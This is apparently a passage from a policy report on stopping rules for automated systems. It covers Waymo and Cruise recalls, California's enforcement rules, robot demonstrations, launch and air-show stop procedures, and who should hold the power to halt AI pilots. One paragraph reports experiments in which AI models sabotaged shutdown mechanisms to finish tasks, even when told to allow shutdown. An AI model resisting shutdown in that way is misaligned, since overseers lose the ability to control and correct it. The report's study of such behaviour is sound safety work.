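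In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove five million miles would have a 5% to 39% chance of such a crash, so several million miles without one would have been weak evidence that the cars were safe.

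Cruise never regained its California permit to run cars without safety drivers, though it resumed some testing with them in other states in 2024. General Motors announced late that year that it would stop funding the robotaxi service.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest American robotaxi operator. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The Austin school district counted 19 cases between August and late November 2025 in which bus cameras recorded Waymo cars passing anyway. At least five came after Waymo had told the district it was updating the software.

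On 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running in the morning and afternoon, until the company had fixed the fault. Waymo refused. In December it recalled about 3,000 cars for a software change it had already made. More violations followed in January, though no child had been hurt.

The district's proposal was sensible because it would have stopped the cars only during the hours when the failure could occur. Waymo would still have lost much of its commuter business, and some of its passengers would have ridden with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. But Waymo offered no alternative limit, such as accepting the restriction after a set number of further violations. The district could only ask again or turn to federal investigators.

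A district police official argued that the software was not learning, because 98% of people caught passing a bus once are never caught again. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because one driver may encounter a stopped bus a few times a month, while the city's Waymo cars, all running the same software, encounter them all day. A fair comparison would use violations per stopped bus. Still, violations that continue after a repair are evidence that it did not fully work.

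### Waymo on the freeways, 2026

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car drove past warnings of a freeway closure, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these cases on 20 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). Cars entered active construction zones again on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway service only after that, more than five weeks after the first case. The committee could have ended freeway driving in April, but it seems that no published limit required it to.

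In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. The recall notice explained that a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA cited 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports. It was the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

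Waymo had resumed freeway rides by 29 July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported that the rides resumed in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with software meant to recognise scenes and choose routes better.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody had been hurt.

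The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame case. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. A spokesperson told KQED that this had happened despite restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). The order applied to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for public service and for testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). It became public on 17 November.

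By then Waymo had also paused freeway service in other states, where the California DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Extending the pause to other states was the right decision, because software that misreads a closure in Burlingame may well misread one in Phoenix. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. No news of a restart had appeared by the start of December.

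### What California's rule requires

California issued its order under regulations it had adopted in April. Before then, the DMV had formally acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. In October 2021, the driving software in a Pony.ai test car shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a sign. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors. The state withdrew Pony.ai's permit and restored it by late 2022, but now required a safety driver.

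The new rules let the department restrict part of a service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, it can limit the size of a fleet or the places, speeds and weather in which the cars drive. It can also limit their hours or require a test driver in the car. How quickly it can act depends on what it finds:

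| Finding | When the order takes effect | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk of an accident, injury or death | After 30 days' written notice | Before the order takes effect, if the company asks within ten days |
| Imminent hazard | Immediately | Within 21 days of a request, with the order still in force |

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" of causing or worsening a severe injury if the cars keep driving until an investigation is complete. The definition does not depend on a number of incidents or a rate per mile. The department can also act immediately without estimating risk, for example when a company misrepresents safety information or has an open federal recall of its driving software.

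The DMV does set numerical limits in other rules. Staff must answer an emergency line within 30 seconds, and a company must order its cars away from an emergency within two minutes of a request. An ordinary car must drive 50,000 test miles before its maker can apply to run a public service. In SFCTA (2025), its comments on a draft of the rules, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority called for at least a million miles. It pointed out that a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 25 miles a day, would reach 50,000 miles in 20 days. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an incident rules out only rates above about one in 17,000 miles. A million miles would rule out rates above one in 333,000, but would still provide almost no evidence about the rate of deaths.

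It makes sense to define an imminent hazard without a minimum number of injuries. Nobody had been hurt on Route 101, so a rule that required two injuries would have let the cars continue. Without that requirement, the department could act on what was likely to happen to a road crew.

The drawback is that nobody could have known in September how many incursions would lead to an order. Waymo and construction workers therefore had no set limit to refer to when cars drove into work zones. The DMV could keep its general power and add a fixed limit, for example by requiring a company to leave the freeways if its cars enter two active construction zones within 90 days. Under that rule, the April cases would probably have ended Waymo's freeway driving by 19 April, a month before the 18 May incursions.

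The regular reports would also make such a limit hard to apply. Companies with a permit to serve the public must report collisions and file quarterly figures on miles driven, system failures and stuck cars that a person had to move. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so the department may learn of it only from a police officer's notice, a complaint or an online video.

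Before restarting, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department has not said publicly how many closures the cars must pass correctly, or in what conditions.

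### Fewer crashes, and the same mistake again

Waymo says that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone. It drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Since 2021, NHTSA has recorded 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths across all companies. Human drivers are involved in most of the roughly 40,000 road deaths in the United States each year.

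If those figures are right, halting the cars can also hurt people. Suppose that passengers who lose their robotaxis travel with human drivers instead, who would cause ten injury crashes a month over the same miles. At an 82% lower rate, the robotaxis would cause about two. Halting the whole fleet would then lead to about eight more injury crashes a month, and the victims would not know that the halt had contributed. Judged on total injury crashes alone, the halt would be justified only if the fault would otherwise cause at least about eight a month.

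This is a serious argument against taking a whole fleet off the road for one fault, but it is much weaker against California's order, which still allowed the cars on ordinary streets. Many passengers could therefore still take a robotaxi by a slower route. The order should be judged by how Waymo compares with human drivers on freeways, and the overall figures are little help with that. Waymo opened freeways to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles in those figures probably came from other roads.

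Even an accurate total hides rare failures. Suppose a fleet caused 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have caused 100. A new fault then sends 13 cars into construction zones, and one in 20 such incursions injures a worker. That adds 0.65 injury crashes on average, and the fleet's advantage falls from 82% to about 81%. Nobody watching only the total would notice, although road crews would be in much more danger.

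The faults also put different people at risk. Passengers gain most from a car that rarely crashes, but the bus fault endangers schoolchildren and the freeway fault endangers road workers. A lower average crash rate does not make up for exposing a worker to a danger that human drivers seldom pose. Because every car runs the same software, they can all make the same mistake in the same place. Three cars entered the closure at Burlingame, a mistake that three human drivers would have had to make separately.

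Similarly, the housing benefit chatbot's error total would look excellent if it made half as many errors as the telephone staff, even if it wrongly refused nearly every recently widowed resident.

### Counting each kind of failure

A deployer can catch such faults by giving each dangerous kind of failure its own count. It should compare that count with the number of chances the system had to fail in that way:

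| Waymo's failure | Exposure that matters | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | Stopped school buses met | 19 cases in Austin by November 2025, and more after a repair |
| Entering a freeway construction zone | Closures met | 13 cases in April and May 2026, and at least three in November, after a repair |
| Driving into standing water | Flooded stretches met | A case on 20 April 2026 that led to a recall |
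| Stopping in traffic during a power cut | Traffic lights without power met | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in San Francisco in December 2025 |

The flooded road shows why it matters how often the fleet has met a hazard. An empty Waymo car detected a stretch of water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* (2026). That would be alarming if the fleet had met only ten flooded roads, even though one such case in tens of millions of miles sounds negligible. In the power cut, the problem was the number of stopped cars. One stationary car is usually in a safe state, but hundreds can block a fire engine. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times on the day of the power cut and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

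Separate counts can also show how well a repair worked. The 13 freeway cases occurred within about 38 days. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 34 more in the 100 days between the July restart and the incursion at Burlingame. If the three cars there were the only cases, the software change prevented roughly nine in ten. This estimate is rough because the number of closures the cars met in each period is not public and there may have been other cases. But Waymo and the DMV could both have had a point in November, since the repair may have helped a great deal and still left a risk that no road crew should have to accept. A tolerable rate of incursions, agreed before the restart, would have settled whether the improvement or the remaining risk mattered more.

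Tracking many kinds of failure raises the risk of a false halt, as checking the results repeatedly does. If a deployer tracks 20 kinds and allows a 5% risk of a false halt for each, a safe system has a 64% chance of triggering at least one halt, assuming the counts are independent. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the deployer can allow each kind 0.25%. In the betting version of Wald's test described earlier, that raises the total needed for a halt from 20 to 400. If each incident multiplies the total by four, a halt then takes at least five incidents instead of three. Five is too many for a fault that could kill a child, so the deployer should give the most serious failures a larger share of the 5%, or halt after just one of them, and leave less for the mild ones.

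False halts also matter less if each one restricts only part of the service. A deployer can match every kind of failure to a restriction that prevents it from recurring. If cars passed stopped school buses, the deployer would end driving during school bus hours, and if they entered construction zones, it would end driving on freeways. The deployer would still have to stop the whole fleet after a failure that could happen anywhere, such as dragging a person after a collision.

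The deployer should list the types of failure before launch, because afterwards it is easy to argue about which incidents belong together. Waymo could describe a closed ramp, a closed lane and a police traffic break as three unrelated events, while a critic could count them as one pattern of "failure to obey temporary traffic control". Types based on who is in danger are harder to reinterpret. For example, "entering an area reserved for people working on the road" covers the ramp and the lane, whatever caused the mistake, while the traffic break belongs under a separate entry.

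The records from Austin and the freeways suggest that if a dangerous failure happens again after the company has declared it repaired, the matching restriction should take effect that day. This trigger also works for failures missing from the list. In Austin, it would have kept the cars off the road during school bus hours from November 2025. In California, it would have closed the freeways to Waymo on 5 November instead of 11 November. The rule can be applied without estimating a tolerable failure rate. It could be too strict if a repair had removed nearly all of the risk, but the company could avoid that by stating beforehand how many failures it expected to remain.

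The same counts can supply the restart condition. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes without a mistake. It could collect them with specialists behind the wheel, so a failure would be unlikely to hurt anyone. Sixty cars that each met five closures a night would finish in ten nights. The closures would have to be different, though, because software that handles a closure correctly once will probably do so again, and 60 passes of the same closure provide little more evidence than one.

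## How does a stopping rule work in a live demonstration?

A fleet of self-driving cars can build a long record within days, but a robot that dances at a trade fair for 20 minutes produces almost no evidence about its failure rate. Suppose it kicks 50 times per show, with one chance in 1,000 of hitting somebody each time. About 95% of its shows would pass without it hitting anyone, so the organiser would learn very little from a clean rehearsal.

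Because a stopping rule for a live demonstration can't depend on rates, it needs conditions for starting, triggers based on single events, and a named person who is free to stop the demonstration. Rocket launch teams and air show directors have worked this way for decades.

### Rocket launches

Launch teams call their starting conditions launch commit criteria. Artemis II, NASA's crewed mission around the Moon, had separate weather limits for each step of the launch process, according to Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026). The launch director could keep the rocket off the pad if the chance of lightning was above 10%. Fuelling could not begin if the average temperature over 24 hours was below 41.4°F, and the rocket could not launch if peak winds were above a limit of 29 to 39 knots, depending on height. The weather team reported the conditions and the launch director made the decision. A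 robot's operator could likewise set one list of conditions for letting the audience in and a stricter one for the robot's first fast movement.

Lightning shows why teams set such limits beforehand. Apollo 12 and a later rocket, Atlas/Centaur-67, both triggered lightning during launch, and the second was destroyed. NASA reports that no rocket launched in the United States has triggered or encountered lightning since teams began applying strict lightning criteria. The criteria also cause many delays. Roeder, Sardonia and colleagues report in *Avoiding Triggered Lightning Threat to Space Launch from the Eastern Range* that weather delayed or cancelled a third of countdowns in Florida in the late 1990s.

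NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* set out who could stop a Space Shuttle countdown. Until 31 seconds before liftoff, requests for a hold went to the test director, who had one of the three consoles with a hold switch. The countdown then paused at the next preset point. These points came just before steps such as starting the power units. In the last 31 seconds, the countdown could no longer be paused, so pressing any hold switch ended the launch attempt. For the final nine minutes, one operator also had to press a cutoff switch if the launch team asked, and software halted the count automatically if a measurement went out of range.

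Range safety means protecting people on the ground from a rocket that goes off course in flight. The American rules for commercial launches, in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, allow an average of no more than one public casualty per 10,000 launches. An operator that relies on ending a flight early to meet that standard sets limits on the flight in advance. If the rocket crosses one, a safety system has to end the flight, which it can do by shutting down the engines or destroying the rocket.

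Three details of these rules would suit a robot show:

- The limits have to allow for the delay between crossing a limit and the safety system acting.
- If the operator loses track of the rocket and it could cross a limit, the system has to end the flight. A robot should similarly stop if the camera watching the audience fails.
- Operators have to design the limits so that ending a flight doesn't put the public at more risk than continuing. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, so its operator needs to know whether the stop button makes it freeze, crouch or collapse.

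### Air displays

At a British air show, the flying display director is responsible for the safety of the flying. The Civil Aviation Authority's guidance *Flying Displays and Special Events* (2024, since updated) requires the director to set and publish minimum weather conditions in advance. For example, a solo aerobatic display in most aircraft needs a cloud base of at least 1,000 feet and visibility of at least 5 km. Each pilot must also keep to minimum heights and distances from the crowd.

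The event organiser runs everything else but answers to the director on air safety. At shows with seven or more display items, the director must have no other duties. At smaller shows, one person may be both organiser and director, although the authority recommends separating the roles. A committee of specialists also watches the flying. It can stop any performer, and it can stop the whole display if it can't consult the director.

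The director uses fixed phrases on the radio, and each has a set consequence:

| Call | Reason | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Too low" or "too close" | The aircraft has broken a minimum | Acknowledges, corrects and continues |
| "Terminate" | An outside problem, such as birds or another aircraft | Suspends the display, and may resume if both the pilot and the director agree |
| "Stop" | Concern about the pilot's fitness or competence, or the need for a third warning | Ends the display and may not restart it |

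A "stop" call also provisionally suspends a civilian pilot's permission to perform at displays, and the director must report the call to the Civil Aviation Authority. The authority's *Display Season 2019 Mid-Season Update* (2019) reports that a Gazelle helicopter received a "stop" call that year after its pilot became disorientated over the sea and flew too low.

The distinction between "terminate" and "stop" would work well for robots. If a visitor steps over the barrier, the operator could pause the show and resume once the visitor has left. If the robot makes a movement that isn't in its routine, the show should end for the day, because nobody can find the cause while an audience waits.

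The warnings also record near misses. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Mid-Season Update* (2026) reports one "too low" call and 23 "too close" calls that season as of August 2026. One show produces too few warnings to reveal a pattern, but a company that puts on hundreds of robot shows a year could pool its warnings and apply a rate trigger to the whole series.

### How far away people must be

Factory engineers have a formula for how far from a dangerous machine a sensor must detect an approaching person. It comes from the standard ISO 13855:

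S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which the person approaches, and T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. C is an allowance for, among other things, how far an arm can reach past the sensor before triggering it. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, describes how the 2024 edition divides C into two allowances. Engineers who measure T use the longest of ten measurements, not the average.

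The standard walking speed is 1.6 metres a second. If a robot takes 0.8 seconds to stop, then

S = 1.6 × 0.8 + C = 1.28 metres + C

The distance is measured from the farthest point the robot's foot or hand can reach, not from its body. A rope alone at 1.28 metres is not enough, because the formula assumes a sensor there triggers the stop as soon as someone crosses.

A robot that walks towards the audience needs more room. Suppose it moves at one metre a second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.5 seconds. It travels 0.30 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, which adds 0.55 metres to S. Other changes matter even more:

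| Situation | Calculation | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor stops a robot that stays in place | 1.6 × 0.8 | 1.28 m |
| The robot is walking towards the visitor | 1.28 + 0.55 | 1.83 m |
| A child runs at 3 metres a second | 3 × 0.8 | 2.40 m |
| A person takes one second to notice and press the button | 1.6 × 1.8 | 2.88 m |
| The robot finishes a five-second sequence before stopping | 1.6 × 5 | 8.00 m |

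ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) doesn't cover a running child, because it applies only to people aged 14 and over and leaves out running, jumping and falling. It also doesn't cover machines that topple over. At a family event the formula therefore gives only a lower limit, and the organiser needs a solid barrier that children can't easily climb, far enough from the robot that it can't reach them if it falls.

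### Humanoid robots in front of crowds

In November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip during a kindergarten visit to a science museum in Xiangyang, China. The worker demonstrating the robot had misjudged the safe distance. The girl's parents and the museum took more than nine months to settle the dispute, according to *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

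In 胡's second case, four humanoid robots performed in a shopping centre in Linyi in March 2026. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot's leg hit a boy partway through a martial arts sequence. Someone from the rental company said the robots could not stop a routine in time once they had received the command.

The staff had a sensible boundary but apparently no working way to stop the robots when someone crossed it. The last row of the table shows that a robot that takes five seconds to finish its sequence needs eight metres of clear space, which few shopping centres can spare. The company could have divided the routine into one-second movements, each ending in a stable pose where the robot checked for a stop command. These poses would work like the shuttle's hold points and cut the distance to about 1.6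 metres plus allowances. If the robot could not do this, the operator should not have started a routine with kicks.

*Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) reported that a video of a humanoid robot kicking a small child at an event in China spread online in June 2026. Engineers said that the robot was working "as intended", according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). That may well be true, since a robot can perform a kick correctly while a child is standing in the way. If so, a rule to stop the show when the robot malfunctions would not have protected the child. The rule has to stop the show whenever a person enters the space the robot needs, even if the robot is working properly.

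Part of the problem is that almost anyone can put on a robot show. A former robot operator told Hu that the job requires no licence and a quick learner can pick it up in an hour or two. Zhou Di, an engineer, said many shows don't reduce the robots' force and range of movement to safer levels because that would make the performance less impressive. He also said emergency stop buttons may be awkwardly placed. A district of Beijing has begun testing an approval scheme for commercial robot shows, with safety officers on site and electronic fences to keep the robots inside the performance area.

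### Toyota's e-Palette

The e-Palette is a self-driving electric bus that Toyota adapted to carry athletes around their village at the Tokyo Olympics and Paralympics. Before the Games, Toyota planned to run a dozen or more on a continuous loop, each with an operator on board. The service lasted longer than most demonstrations, but it was also meant to show off a new technology, and it had a fixed end date.

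At about 2 pm on 26 August 2021, an e-Palette bus turning right at a junction detected a person and stopped. The operator judged that the way was clear and restarted it. Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, was crossing the road. The operator had begun to slow down when the sensor detected Kitazono and applied the brakes. The operator then pulled the emergency brake, but the bus hit Kitazono before it could stop. He had cuts and bruises and missed his event, according to BBC's *Tokyo 2020*.

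By the next day all the buses were out of service, Toyota (2021) announced. They returned at 3 pm on 31 August, five days after the collision. In its account of the restart, Toyota (2021) listed the changes:

- Operators now controlled acceleration, braking and stopping by hand.
- Each bus had a second crew member and a louder warning sound.
- The number of guides at junctions rose from six to more than 20, with separate guides for vehicles and pedestrians.

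The organising committee allowed the restart after staff had trained and made test runs. Suspending every bus after one collision was right, because the same thing could have happened at any junction without signals. The changes also addressed the cause better than a software update alone would have. Toyota had found that two guides could not watch everyone at the junction, and that the guides had no good way to coordinate with the operators. But Toyota did not say what counted as passing the test runs.

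The bus had an automatic brake and a person free to stop it, but both acted too late. The failure was in the decision to restart. A condition for restarting, such as a signal from a guide that the crossing was clear, might have prevented the collision. The organisers could have foreseen the need for one, because they knew that visually impaired athletes would move in for the Paralympics. Organisers should check the starting conditions again when the audience changes.

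### Demonstrations online

In an online demonstration, three settings can serve a similar purpose to the barrier and stop button on a stage. The first is a delay before output appears. Suppose a company lets the public question a new voice assistant during a broadcast. If a reviewer needs four seconds to recognise a harmful answer and one second to block it, the delay must be at least five seconds, just as a robot's stopping time determines how far away people must be. Without a delay, the reviewer, much like the physicians who watched AMIE's chats, can react only after the answer has reached people. If the reviewer's connection fails, the software should hold back all answers.

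A cap on users keeps the reviewers from falling behind. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each written answer can check 12 a minute. If 200 people each ask one question a minute, the company needs to provide 17 reviewers or admit fewer people. The cap also limits the damage if nobody checks answers in advance. If one answer in 100 is harmful and the company takes ten minutes to notice and shut the system down, 200 users asking questions at that rate will receive about 20 harmful answers, while 20 users will receive about two.

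The company should also set an end time, as Amsterdam did for Smart Check, and have the software close the demonstration automatically. The company can then insist on rechecking the starting conditions before anyone extends the demonstration. If Meta had announced Galactica as a two-day demonstration, it could have closed the website on schedule without appearing to give in to its critics. The other triggers are still necessary, since Tay did most of its damage in less than a day.

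### The audience and the sponsor

The person who stops a live demonstration does so in front of an audience that may include ticket holders and journalists invited by the sponsor. The most dangerous movement is often the finale that people came to see. That person also has only a second or two to decide whether to press the stop button, which is too little time to weigh a possible injury against an angry client.

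Robot rental makes this harder. The former operator told 胡 that the venue's host kept the crowd in order while the rental team ran the robot. The person who can stop the robot may therefore be watching it instead of the children, and may also want the host to book another show. A guard at the barrier could see a child climb over but have no stop button. The simplest remedy is to give the guard a second stop button and instructions to press it whenever anyone crosses, without asking the operator first.

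Sponsors can also influence the decision to restart. Toyota made the bus and was a leading sponsor of the Tokyo Games. It investigated the collision with the organising committee, which then decided to resume the service while the police were still investigating. The Paralympics ended on 5 September, so waiting another week would have ended the service for good. Nobody independent of the event appears to have approved the restart, though none of this shows that it was unsafe.

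Before the show, an organiser can reduce some of the pressure to keep going. The contract can guarantee the performers' and operators' fees even if somebody stops the show early. The presenter can have a recorded version ready, and can tell the audience at the start that the robot will pause if anyone comes too close. People who expect pauses are less likely to see one as a failure. The organiser can also schedule one pause in the programme, so that the crew has practised stopping in front of an audience before it has to.

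## Who should hold the decision to stop?

A guard at a robot show can hold a stop button because the danger is in plain sight and a mistaken stop costs the audience a few minutes. In a pilot, the danger may appear only in a count of errors, and a halt can cost people a service they need. Six kinds of holder are worth considering, and each has a weakness:

| Who could stop the pilot | Speed | Knowledge | Independence from the project | Who answers for a mistake |
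|---|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic switch | Seconds | Only what it measures | High, unless the team can change its settings | Whoever set the limit |
| Front-line staff | Minutes | Single cases, in detail | Low if the project's manager is their boss | Often the staff, even without real control |
| The deployer's executives | Hours to days | Costs, contracts and what staff tell them | Low | The executives |
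| An independent committee | Days to weeks | All the results, if the deployer hands them over | High | The deployer, if the committee only advises |
| A regulator | Hours to months | What companies disclose, plus complaints | High | Officials, before courts and voters |
| The people exposed | Immediate, for their own use | Their own case | High | Nobody |

### Who has stopped AI systems so far

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) provides most of the evidence. It examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database and set aside 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, private organisations, such as the developer, made 76, public agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. The remaining 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, which is what most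 people picture when they hear "kill switch".

Perez also asked what had been missing when nothing stopped the system:

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| Someone could have stopped it and did not | 340 | 28% |
| The means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to require a stop | 506 | 42% |
| Somebody would first have had to build the technology | 126 | 10% |

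In no incident was a stop impossible even in principle.

The third row is about whether anyone could have made operators switch off their systems, not whether operators were allowed to do so themselves. For example, American courts used a program called COMPAS for years to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending it. A city can switch off its own chatbot whenever it likes, so its most likely failure is the one in the second row.

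The pattern reverses for systems that act on the world. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. Of the 35 agentic incidents where a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology and five lacked the authority. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and six involved software agents. Technology was also missing in 51 of the 64 incidents with physical harm where a stop was possible but absent. Eighteen of those 51 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

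In Perez's data, stops were more common for agentic systems (32%) than for systems that assist a human decision (23%) or for simpler tools (18%). Agentic systems may be more dangerous, or institutions may be warier of them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How reliable are these figures?

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first sorting of the incidents. Each read a summary and up to eight reports of every incident and applied fixed definitions without seeing the other's answers. They agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most incidents fall into the same category. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models had modest scores of 0.46 on the first question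 and 0.32 on the second.

Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules fixed before the final tally, and resolved the remaining cases against the paper's thesis. Resolving them the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80% to 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 83%, so the 80% figure describes the database fairly reliably. The models can still make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

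The finding about missing authority is much weaker because it depends on how the study classifies harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes. The study's rules count these as legal gaps, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases where authority was the missing element. One could reasonably call those gaps technical, since no filter reliably catches such content in advance. Authority would then be the missing element in 257 of 632 cases, or 41%, instead of 80%.

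Stops are also hard to define. Perez counts Uber's decision to suspend testing after its car killed Elaine Herzberg, even though the harm was already complete. But when a security robot knocked into a small child at a shopping mall and the mall took its robots off patrol within days, Perez recorded no stop, because a withdrawal after a completed harm doesn't count.

Finally, the database collects things that went wrong, so a case is less likely to be reported if an operator halts the system early enough to prevent harm. The 80% therefore does not measure the chance that an operator will leave a harmful system running.

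### Switches and front-line staff

An automatic switch can act within seconds, regardless of pressure from a sponsor or mayor. The main objection is that it responds only to what software can count, so someone has to read the chatbot's answers before the switch can respond to a wrong one.

An AI agent might also interfere with its own off switch. Perez describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt made most models more likely to resist. These were staged tests, and Perez found resistance in only two of the 1,213 incidents. A deployer can still avoid the problem by cutting off something the model doesn't control. A model can send a letter only through another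 program, so the city can revoke that program's access to the mail system, whatever the model produces.

Unlike a switch, caseworkers can recognise a wrong refusal on the day it happens and understand how it will affect the resident. The objection to giving them the decision is that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom needs intervention. Their attention fades, and they tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong. In a review cited by Perez, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they justify the use of algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform. Staff in that position may also take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent.

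Sampling helps with attention, because a caseworker who reads 400 conversations a week has a task of fixed size. Staff also need to know that a mistaken pause won't count against them. Utah's prescription pilots have a similar rule for handing cases to a human. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must treat these handoffs as a sign that the tool is working correctly, and the agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by making fewer of them.

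### The deployer's executives

Executives can weigh things that a caseworker cannot, such as whether the telephone line has enough staff to take over and what the supplier's contract allows. They can act on a suspicion without waiting for a threshold, and they are clearly accountable if they don't. In Perez's data, private organisations made more stops than any other group.

They also have the most to lose from a halt. The city's rule gives the decision to the head of the benefits office instead of the chatbot project's manager, but the head of the office still works for the mayor, who publicly promoted the chatbot.

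### Data monitoring committees

Drug trials have the most developed answer to this conflict of interest. The sponsor sets up a data monitoring committee, which sees how each group of patients is doing while the sponsor does not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current advice in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace guidance from 2006. The draft is not yet final, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, and even the final version would only make recommendations. The FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot consent.

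The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the members. Most are doctors in the relevant field or specialists in running trials, and one should be a biostatistician who knows the methods. A trial with unusually high risks may also need an ethicist. Members may accept a fee for serving, but they should have no other ongoing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also considers people unsuitable if they are known to hold strong views about the treatment. But it warns against defining independence so strictly that the researchers who know most about the subject cannot serve.

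The committee works under a written charter, which all its members should accept before the first interim analysis and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter covers:

- the questions the committee will answer and the recommendations it may make
- when it meets, who may attend and how many members make a quorum
- who prepares the results, who may see them and how they stay confidential

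Committee meetings usually begin with an open session, where the sponsor's staff and the investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data. They then leave, and the committee members study each group's results with the statistician who prepared them. The FDA treats results as unblinded even if the groups are labelled only A and B, because the results can still reveal which group is which. The committee should see benefits as well as harms, since it can't otherwise judge whether a side effect is worth tolerating.

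Withholding interim results from the sponsor protects the trial. A sponsor that knew its drug was losing might change the trial to get a better result. Not knowing also lets the sponsor change the trial in response to outside news without anyone suspecting its motives.

### Why the committee only advises

Even with all this information, the committee can only recommend. The FDA states that the sponsor makes the final decision on whether to end the trial. The international standard from ICH, the body through which drug regulators agree on common rules, has long assigned the roles the same way. Its current version is ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025). In the older definition, reproduced in ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), the committee's task is to "recommend to the sponsor whether to continue, modify, or stop a trial".

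The best argument for this arrangement is that the sponsor is legally responsible for the trial. It has to look after patients already taking the drug, warn the investigators and report to the regulator. A committee that took over those duties would become part of the trial's management and lose the independence that makes it useful.

Sponsors have reason to take the committee's advice seriously because other people may see it. The committee gives its reasons in writing. The FDA asks sponsors to report every recommendation that concerns safety and can request the committee's records after the trial, so there would be evidence if a sponsor ignored a warning.

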